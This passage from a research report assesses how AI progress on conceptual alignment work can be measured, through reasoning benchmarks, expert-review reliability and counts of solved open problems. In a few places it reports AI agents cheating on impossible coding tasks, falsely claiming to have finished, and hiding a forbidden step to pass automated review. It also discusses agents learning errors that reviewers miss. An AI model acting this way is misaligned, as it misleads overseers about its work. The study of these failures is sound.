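Two smaller benchmarks avoid these rating problems by testing something narrower. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences fit together. For example, one copy of a model might give a 30% probability that current AI systems are conscious, while another gives a 40% probability that they are conscious and can suffer. At least one answer must be wrong, because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Models generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints like this one, of 18 types, but Cooper and colleagues count only the 567 they checked and approved themselves.

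Consistency checks can provide good evidence that a model reasons poorly, but only weak evidence that it reasons well. A model would pass if it answered 50% to both questions, or if it had a coherent but absurd theory of consciousness.

DTBench consists of questions about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, or about what someone has predicted. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Philosophers still disagree about what the player should do, but a question about what a particular decision theory recommends can have a correct answer. The benchmark has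 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of these questions. Another 130 questions, about which choice the model itself favours, don't count towards the score.

According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of the 407 questions right, and a perfect model should get all or nearly all right. Claude Fable 5 gets 98%. This shows that models can follow difficult reasoning within a philosophical theory, but each question has a verifiable answer, so the questions are not conceptual in the researchers' sense.

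### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three benchmarks, with weights of 60% for LMCA and 20% each for ACCoRD and DTBench. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. With a ceiling of 85 for LMCA and 100 for the others, the ceiling of the index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026 the best model was Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1), about 17 points below the ceiling. If Opus 5 does nearly as well as Fable 5 on DTBench, almost all of the shortfall comes from LMCA and ACCoRD. The score predates Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current score may be higher.

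Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. The researchers loosely expect LMCA to begin saturating around August 2027, and are very uncertain about ACCoRD. DTBench has little room left for improvement, so the index will rise more slowly unless progress on the other two speeds up. The index isn't based on human completion times, so its trend can't be converted into a doubling time and compared with METR's.

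The results give mixed evidence about whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judging conceptual arguments. In the 2025 version of LMCA, newer and larger models generally judged arguments better, in much the same order as on other benchmarks, which fits the idea of one general ability. GPT-5 had a pairwise ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. But the extended "thinking" that developers train models to do before answering made little difference. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4 from 0.099 to 0.094 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes well within the noise. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalise to philosophy.

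That comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the prompt told every model to think step by step, whether or not its thinking mode was on. In a small later test, reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave its ratings immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. The index also ranks the top models differently from many outside benchmarks. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on those benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 here, even though the researchers substituted Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused.

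### Training a model to judge arguments

If a model's judgment lags because developers have few scores to train it on, a modest number of expert ratings might help. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers had the model answer with a single digit from 0 to 9. They then averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of using only the digit it chose. This method produces the same rating every time and doesn't require experts to write out their reasoning.

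They then fine-tuned the model on LMCA's ratings, rewarding it for placing most of its probability on the expert's rating and some on nearby digits. If they had trained only on the average, the model could have learned to give a middling rating by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model ranked the test critiques better than the original model did in all five. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one of the five splits, they trained a version for twelve passes through the data instead of three. Training on only 262 critiques reduced its error from 0.111 to 0.053.

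Most of the gain came from rejecting bad critiques, particularly those written by models. In one test set, the expert rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. The untrained model rated them 0.72 on average and gave 29% of them 0.9 or more. It also overrated bad human-written critiques, but gave only 10% of those 0.9 or more. After training, it gave no bad critique of either kind a score that high.

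The untrained model may have treated fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. The dataset's construction could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers had selected some model-written critiques that other model judges overrated. To see whether training had merely taught the model to distrust a certain style, they tested it on reworded critiques. The improvement remained, so it can't have come only from memorising the original wording. Results on Mandarin translations were less clear. The trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions, but the version trained for longer improved almost as much in Mandarin as in English.

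A model could still be using cues that remain after rewording, such as the kind of objection that models tend to raise. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned to judge arguments or learned one expert's preferences, because nearly all the ratings in both the training and test sets involve Cooper. And learning to recognise very bad critiques is easier than learning to tell a good critique from an excellent one, but a researcher choosing between two promising ideas needs something closer to the harder skill.

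The researchers hope to use such judges to train models to write better arguments, but they haven't tried this yet. They expect those models to find weaknesses in the judges, as Wen and colleagues' agents did with their automatic score.

### Finding counterexamples and repairing definitions

The people who worked on corrigibility had to propose definitions, find cases where they failed, and write better ones. Judging a short critique is only a small part of that work. LMCA can also test whether models write good critiques. A second model grades the critiques using the rubric and some rated examples, but these results don't yet count towards the index.

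In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested a simple version of the whole cycle. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote short definitions of 20 everyday concepts, such as "friend", "weed" and "to lie". A model tried to describe a case that the definition got wrong, and another copy of it or a different model revised the definition to handle that case. The models then repeated both steps. In the main single-model experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, six times for each concept.

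The study first had Opus 4.5 and human raters judge 60 counterexamples that Opus 4.5 had written. The human raters were Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. On average, they accepted 32% of the counterexamples as valid, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Opus 4.5 disagreed with a human rater in 108 of the 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those it accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

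In one of the easy cases, the definition described a game as an activity done for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. All five people and Opus 4.5 accepted it. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't consider such play a game. Opus 4.5 accepted it, partly because developmental psychologists and game theorists call it one. That appeal to authority would have no strength under LMCA's rubric.

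The people also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and was 0.42 between Opus 4.5 and the majority of people. By that measure, Opus 4.5 agreed with the group at least as well as its members agreed with each other, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because majority verdicts are less noisy than individual ones. Opus 4.5 also erred mostly by accepting too much, as Opus 4 did with the first critique of Aunt Dahlia and the untrained Qwen model did with bad critiques.

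A correlation can miss this kind of error. People and Opus 4.5 also rated how important each counterexample was, and the model's ratings correlated fairly well with the human consensus, at 0.59, even though it accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples. LMCA's current score also misses this error, because a model that added 0.2 to its rating of every critique would get the same score. The error matters little when someone only wants to know which of two critiques is better, but it matters a great deal when they let a model decide whether an argument is good enough to rely on.

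Repeated rounds of criticism didn't steadily improve the definitions. When one copy of Opus 4.5 raised counterexamples and another revised the definition, the model judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17 to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards. These figures are probably too high, because the model accepted counterexamples much more readily than people did. Once the obvious flaws were gone, the first copy kept raising objections and the second kept changing the definition in response, though most of the objections were mistaken. In definitions of "expert", for example, the requirement that an expert understand principles was added or removed about four times in ten rounds.

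In a longer experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took random turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and many became lists of special cases. The definitions' accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. Letting the models see all the earlier definitions and counterexamples didn't help.

Drucker and Mahowald didn't give people the same task, so their study can't show that philosophers would do better in ten quick rounds. They point out that philosophers have improved their analyses of causation, but over long periods. The models they tested are also no longer the strongest, and the rise in the index since then suggests that newer ones may recognise more of the bad objections. The index doesn't yet test whether newer models would also write better definitions.

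## Can expert judgment take the place of an answer key?

Cooper and colleagues had experts rate one critique at a time. To score AI systems on conceptual alignment research itself, experts would have to judge whole proposals, definitions and papers, much as METR's researchers judged AI-designed evaluations. Their judgments would serve as the scoring rule, but only as a proxy for whether the research is sound. The proxy would be useful only if experts tend to rate sound research above unsound research, and nobody can check this on an open question because the answer isn't known. The available evidence comes from other kinds of judgment and from cases in which several experts judged the same work.

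### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were very good. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. An intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for such cues to go with particular outcomes, and if the expert has had the chance to learn these connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

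Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it. People who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead don't meet them, because the outcomes are nearly unpredictable. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One physician in the early 20th century often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them and confirming his own predictions.

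Experts can't reliably tell from how sure they feel which situation they are in. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could predict how candidates would do in training, and he still felt sure after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so people can be very sure of a conclusion that rests on weak and repetitive evidence.

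Open conceptual alignment work only partly meets the first condition. Bad definitions often fail in familiar ways that an experienced reader can learn to spot. The second condition is a bigger problem. Someone who finds a definition of corrigibility promising may wait many years to find out whether they were right, and until then their feedback is mostly colleagues' opinions. If those colleagues make the same mistake, their approval reinforces it. Some ideas can be checked sooner, since a counterexample can refute a definition in a day and capable models have made some old conjectures testable.

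Kahneman and Klein also observe that professionals are usually expert in only some parts of their work. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, an alignment researcher could be good at judging whether an argument is valid but bad at judging whether a research direction will produce useful results. Researchers get the least feedback on this second kind of judgment, which Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers the field's main bottleneck, along with deciding whether a formal definition captures the right concern.

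These conditions concern intuition, but a reviewer who has a week can also reason through the work. Reasoning helps a great deal with checking a proof or a program, but it helps less with deciding how much the result matters, even after the reviewer has followed every step.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, measured how much a verdict depends on who gives it by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, returned to it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment.

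| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but a second round of review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

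Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's usual leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion made up about half of the variation that remained after correcting for leniency. The half that reviewers shared isn't necessarily accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but still choose badly.

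They then looked up how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which weakens any correlation, and citations measure influence rather than truth. Still, a benchmark for frontier research would mostly need to tell good work from very good work, which is where the committees did worst.

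Most of these papers reported experiments or theorems, so reviewers had something definite to examine. Conceptual papers contain less to examine, so reviewers are unlikely to agree more about them under the same conditions.

 

Specialists with more time might do better than busy conference reviewers, as the experts on LMCA did after hours of discussion.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

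Experts have also compared AI research with human research, though the best-controlled studies used a model that is now long out of date. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to propose one idea each about prompting language models, and had an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas on the same topics. Software rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

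Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs during the study. The reviewers also barely agreed with one another. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, the other half sorted them the same way only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 66% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

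In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent about 103 hours each carrying them out. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating out of 10 | Idea alone | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
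| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead once the projects were finished. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance with so few projects, but the AI ideas' ratings fell further, and that difference was statistically clear. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, where reviewers of the bare ideas had often assumed that a method would work. For most qualities rated, an idea's scores only weakly predicted those of the finished project.

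This result isn't a judgment of current models, but the finding about reviewers depends less on the model. Many conceptual proposals never get a second review after execution, because a researcher can't carry out a definition of corrigibility for three months and see whether it worked. The field therefore often has to rely on ratings like the ones that execution overturned.

### Experts on AI research in 2026

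*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that chose topics in machine learning, ran experiments and wrote papers. The system produced 166 papers in 417 hours, including 13 on AI safety and alignment, which wasn't among the nine topics the researchers had suggested. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. The average rating was 3.17 out of 10, where 6 is good enough to accept, and nobody gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer.

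The reviewers had access to the code and logs, and reported integrity problems in 39 of the papers. They checked for problems such as invented citations and results they couldn't verify. They were most confident about the worst papers, which fits the pattern at NeurIPS in 2014. But they knew an AI system had written everything, and they had no human papers for comparison. Two of the named reviewers had also helped build the system. The ratings give a rough idea of the quality of these papers, but don't show how the same reviewers would have rated a typical human paper.

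*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing the judgment that alignment research needs. Baig and colleagues asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better, and tested whether models made the same choices. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark keeps only preferences they called "strong". Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77% on the 92 remaining pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance.

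Both design choices raise agreement, but they may not raise accuracy as much. Strong confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, as Kahneman found with his officer candidates. Discussion can correct slips, but it can also spread one person's view through the group. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion within each committee hardly changed the correlation between the two committees' scores, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after.

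Replacing the experts with software doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), papers by a system called The AI Scientist improved with each generation of models and came close to the standard of a conference workshop. An automated reviewer scored the papers, and its developers had checked it against real conference decisions. That check can show that the software reproduces the conference committees' decisions, but not that those decisions were right.

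### Errors that reviewers miss

An inconsistent panel can still be useful if its errors cancel out over many papers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they may not cancel once developers train AI systems on the panel's approval. An agent rewarded for research that looks right learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, but has no such reason to avoid the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no person would make them, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can write more than people have time to check, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

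Copies of one model also share weights, training data and reward signals, so they may repeat the same error across many papers. This adds to the hidden overlap that can mislead a safety assessment. If agents start designing the metrics too, a flaw in one metric affects all the research that optimises for it.

Training on reviewers' approval can concentrate the remaining errors among the subtle ones, as Bowkis and colleagues describe, and still make research more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body of research has 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They miss 18 errors, nine of each kind. If training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers catch about half of all errors instead of 82%, and nearly every error they miss is subtle. But they miss only about ten errors, so the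 research has become more reliable. It would become less reliable only if training also created subtle errors, perhaps by rewarding a persuasive wrong answer over an honest report of failure. If the subtle errors doubled to 20, reviewers would miss about 19 errors, one more than before training.

### How much of the argument rests on evidence?

Models sometimes give a false impression of success. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of their 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some of those agents had hidden a forbidden step so that their method would pass an automated review. However, people or monitoring software caught all of these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy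 to catch. The relevant number here is how many cases nobody caught, and that is unknown.

The claim about correlated errors is based on the fact that copies of a model share their weights and training, but we can't tell from this how often they make the same research error. The closest evidence is about how similar agents' ideas are. Si and colleagues' agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Wen and colleagues' agents converged on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points. Agents with similar ideas probably also overlook some of the same things, but neither study counted shared errors.

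Bowkis and colleagues use the history of science to show that experts can be wrong together for a long time. The luminiferous aether is one example, but examples chosen because the consensus failed can't show how often it fails. Their comparison between fields is more informative. Physics usually recovered from its mistakes because experiments exposed them, while psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, recovered less well. They expect alignment to do even worse, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This argument is strong for the first system able to do irreversible harm, but weaker for earlier systems, whose failures people can survive and study.

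That errors will be harder to find in AI-written alignment research than in human research is therefore an expectation based on reasoning. Testing it would require samples of both kinds of research with known errors.

### Better oversight and easier training tasks

One reply is that judging research is easier than producing it. Kahneman and Klein give this some support. Weaker chess players can recognise that a champion's move is good when someone leads them through it, even though they wouldn't have found it. But chess players have all learned from clear outcomes, and the reply is less convincing where judges lack that kind of training.

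AI systems could also help the judges. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2's reviews were at least as good as the top-rated human review for nearly half of the papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did but were less often correct, so they widened the search for errors, but someone still had to check which errors were real.

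Modelling experts' judgments can remove some of their noise. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. Simple statistical models of the individual clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because the models applied the same weights every time. A judge trained on expert ratings, like the one built from LMCA, might be more accurate than the experts for the same reason, but it would also learn any error they make consistently.

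Bowkis and colleagues think breaking a hard judgment into smaller ones is useful as long as people judge the parts better than the whole, which they regard as an open question for alignment. They also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check carefully. A second agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone, and its success would provide a score.

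The other main reply is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent only learns to predict the results of bad tests. Someone also still has to judge the new designs to find out whether the skill has carried over, and judging them was the original difficulty. A good theory of how training generalises would remove the need for this, but researchers don't yet have one that is detailed enough.

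Bowkis and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to practise on questions with known answers. Experts can set problems that only they can judge, then measure whether an oversight method brings non-experts closer to the right verdict. Researchers can also use finished projects that are too recent for a model to have seen in training. Or one team can have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team looks for them. This would give a detection rate, at least for the kinds of error that the first team and its agent can produce.

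### What a sound expert study would need

No study described here combines blind review, a human comparison group and open conceptual work on alignment. A better study could give human researchers and AI systems the same questions and similar access to the literature. It should include every resulting paper, or a random sample, because comparing the best of one group with the average of the other would not show which group does better work.

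Raters shouldn't know who wrote each paper. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) is a partial model. Ten experts rated five AI papers and 15 human ones, after the researchers had removed the human papers' original formatting. But the human papers came from a search that favoured highly cited work, so some raters may have recognised them. Using unpublished papers would avoid that. Software could rewrite the papers in a common style, as in Si and colleagues' study, as long as someone checks that the arguments haven't changed. Raters should also guess each paper's origin, to show whether the blinding worked.

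Several people need to rate each paper. If half of the variation in scores is personal opinion, and the opinions are independent, the average scores of two panels of n raters should correlate at n / (n + 1). That gives 0.75 for panels of three and 0.86 for panels of six. The 2014 NeurIPS committees had at least three reviewers per paper, but their scores correlated at only 0.55, so real panels need more people than the formula implies.

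Raters should come from rival schools and include people who doubt the value of conceptual work, because adding more raters won't remove an error they all share. The study should report each camp's ratings separately, since a paper that persuades people who reject its approach has passed a harder test than one that pleases its supporters. Raters should record a first verdict alone and a second after discussion in separate panels, so that the organisers can see whether discussion leads different panels to the same verdict. Including a few papers with planted flaws would show how much each panel misses.

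The reviewing itself would be affordable. Si and colleagues recorded 52.5 minutes per review and paid $50 for each. At those rates, having six raters review each of 100 papers would take 525 hours and cost $30,000, less than a sixth of what Tang and colleagues spent on producing their papers. Long conceptual papers would take more time to review, but a research funder could afford even several times that amount.

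Finding out whether the raters were right would take the longest. They should write down in advance what would change their minds, such as a counterexample to a definition or an experiment that contradicts a prediction. New raters who haven't seen the original scores could then judge the papers again after three, five and ten years. Citations alone would be a poor substitute, because researchers can go on citing a mistake. Some of the questions would still be open after ten years, but on the others the organisers could check the first verdicts against evidence rather than more opinion.

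## Can solved open problems be counted as a measure of progress?

Another proxy, the number of open problems AI has solved, needs much less expert rating because people already agree that the problems are open. Evaluators list unsolved problems in advance, then record which ones AI resolves, when, and with how much human help. This doesn't require knowing how long a human would take, because a problem's history gives a rough idea of its difficulty. If several capable people have tried a problem and failed, a system that solves it has done something they couldn't.

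Fixing the list of problems in advance matters because people can make almost any result look important afterwards. Mathematicians have the best lists, so it makes sense to look at one of theirs before asking which problems alignment researchers could list.

### How FrontierMath: Open Problems works

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a list of problems that Epoch AI released as a pilot of 14 in January 2026 and expanded to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, mostly from their own research. An editorial board of mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews them for significance.

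Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts open problems into four tiers by how much a solution would matter. A "Moderately Interesting" problem is at least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "Solid Result" would please a strong researcher as typical output, a "Major Advance" would get attention across a broad area such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics. To rate difficulty, the pilot's contributors guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Their guesses, which they warned might be no better than noise, ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years and aren't used in the count of solved problems.

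Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Verifiers are possible because some mathematical objects are much easier to check than to find. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check a given polynomial, but no known search method would find one. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number. The verifier runs the method on large numbers for which nobody knows the answer, and success is strong evidence that the method works, though not a proof. A mathematician also has to confirm a solution before Epoch AI adds it to the total.

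Epoch AI gives each leading model four attempts at a problem. It retires solved problems because a later model could look up the answer, and it therefore doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models. It also doesn't know how many of the problems have solutions, but roughly guesses that between 10% and 40% don't. A verifier can confirm that an object exists but can't confirm that no such object exists, so a perfect system might satisfy only 30 to 45 of 50 verifiers. A proof that a problem has no solution would also count as solving it once mathematicians accepted the proof.

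### Who solved it, and does it still count?

By 31 July 2026, AI had solved three of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to another, which is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places). The researcher credited three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally recorded the problem as solved by AI.

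The day before, Epoch AI had credited the M23 problem to humans. One of its solvers had said that it would probably be impossible to sharply separate the human and AI contributions, and Epoch AI credited a solution to AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and it suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A solution like the one for M23 could therefore move from the human total to the AI total even if nobody had learned anything new about it.

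The list of open problems has changed too. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced in March that AI had solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had tried several times to solve without success. Brian planned to publish the solution. In July, though, Epoch AI removed the problem from the list because it decided, in hindsight, that the problem wasn't notable enough. It had already removed another problem with an AI-generated solution because no solution would be worth publishing by itself.

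Both decisions may be right, but people examine solved problems more closely than unsolved ones. An equally minor problem that AI had failed to solve might still be on the list. Removing problems after they are solved can therefore make AI's share of solutions look too small.

Epoch AI removed two other problems in July because their verifiers might not recognise correct solutions. One of them, the pilot's example of a possible breakthrough, asked for an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing would untie a knot.

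Bloom doubts that any number or set of numbers can capture success on the list. In the editorial board's commentary, published by Epoch AI, he asks whether a method is new, whether it helps with other problems, and whether it changes how mathematicians understand the area. Answering these questions may take years or decades. Epoch AI observed in July, before the larger results of the autumn, that even the most impressive AI contributions had applied known techniques instead of building new theory. A count gives both kinds of solution the same weight, but conceptual alignment research depends heavily on building new theory.

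### Missing failures and forgotten answers

A company that announces only its successes leaves out how many problems it tried. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists this among several weaknesses that the mathematician Terence Tao has found in the evidence on AI mathematics. Companies also often leave the cost and the amount of human guidance unclear. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, each costing less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

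Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark to supply the missing figures. Bloom catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and from the 652 still unsolved he picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

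Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five solved problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem. Counting only the successful attempts would underestimate the cost per solved problem by a factor of at least 30.

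Even a carefully kept list of open problems can omit failed attempts. Epoch AI stopped displaying unsuccessful attempts on the FrontierMath: Open Problems website in June. Readers can still see which problems are unsolved, but not how models fared on them.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Binder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the solutions were already in the literature, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed.

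Adamczewski and Bloom consider this the one weakness on their list that a controlled benchmark doesn't address. It is also a matter of degree. Repeating a forgotten proof adds nothing new, but much mathematical research combines known results in new ways. In alignment, researchers publish many ideas in blog posts and forum comments, often under different names, so it would be even harder to tell whether a model had found an argument or remembered it.

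### The share depends on the list

The choice of problems can affect the count more than the AI system's performance does. Suppose alignment theory has 40 open problems. Ten require a proof or counterexample in a fixed formal setting, and the other 30 require a definition or a research direction. In the first year, an AI system solves six of the formal problems and three of the others. In the second year, it solves the remaining four formal problems and none of the others.

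| Problems on the list | Solved after one year | Solved after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 formal problems | 60% | 100% |
| The 10 formal problems and 10 of the others, one of them solved | 35% | 55% |
| All 40 | 22.5% | 32.5% |

The same work counts as complete success on the first list and less than a third of the job on the last. The percentage also depends on how finely the list-maker divides the problems. Splitting one of the solved formal problems into five parts would have raised the first figure from 60% to 71%, or 10 out of 14.

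Only the first list is easy to compile, because its problems have a clear test for a solution. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says that the bottleneck for FrontierMath: Open Problems is finding ideas for problems that are unsolved, interesting and verifiable. He calls these constraints "somewhat unnatural" even for mathematics. In the board's commentary, Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, where a verifier could check a disproof but not a proof.

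Real lists from the second half of 2026 vary just as widely. Binder ranked open mathematical problems by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them, and counted those resolved since May. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that already have human solutions. The OpenAI figures come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which analyses the results the company released in October.

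| List | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof's third batch, GPT-6 Astra alone | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Binder's ranks 1 to 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Binder's ranks 11 to 30 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Problems that OpenAI gave its internal model | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra on a fixed budget | 68 | 2 | 3% |

The rows differ in models, budgets and human help, so the lists don't explain all of the variation. But GPT-6 Astra produced both the highest and lowest figures, about a month apart, and spending doesn't explain the difference. According to First Proof (2026), its run cost $36, while each Erdős problem had a budget of $300. First Proof chose problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages and had 30 experts grade ordinary written proofs. Bloom chose problems that nobody had solved, and the model also had to write its proofs in Lean.

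The share also depends on what counts as a solution. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 63% solve the whole problem and 27% solve special cases. Counting only the full solutions would reduce the share from 9% to about 6%. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs, so a count from the day of the release would be slightly out of date.

### Prizes and problem lists in alignment

An equivalent list for alignment would need a written statement of each problem, a description of what would resolve it, a record of past attempts, and a named person or group to judge new attempts. Researchers have already produced some of these.

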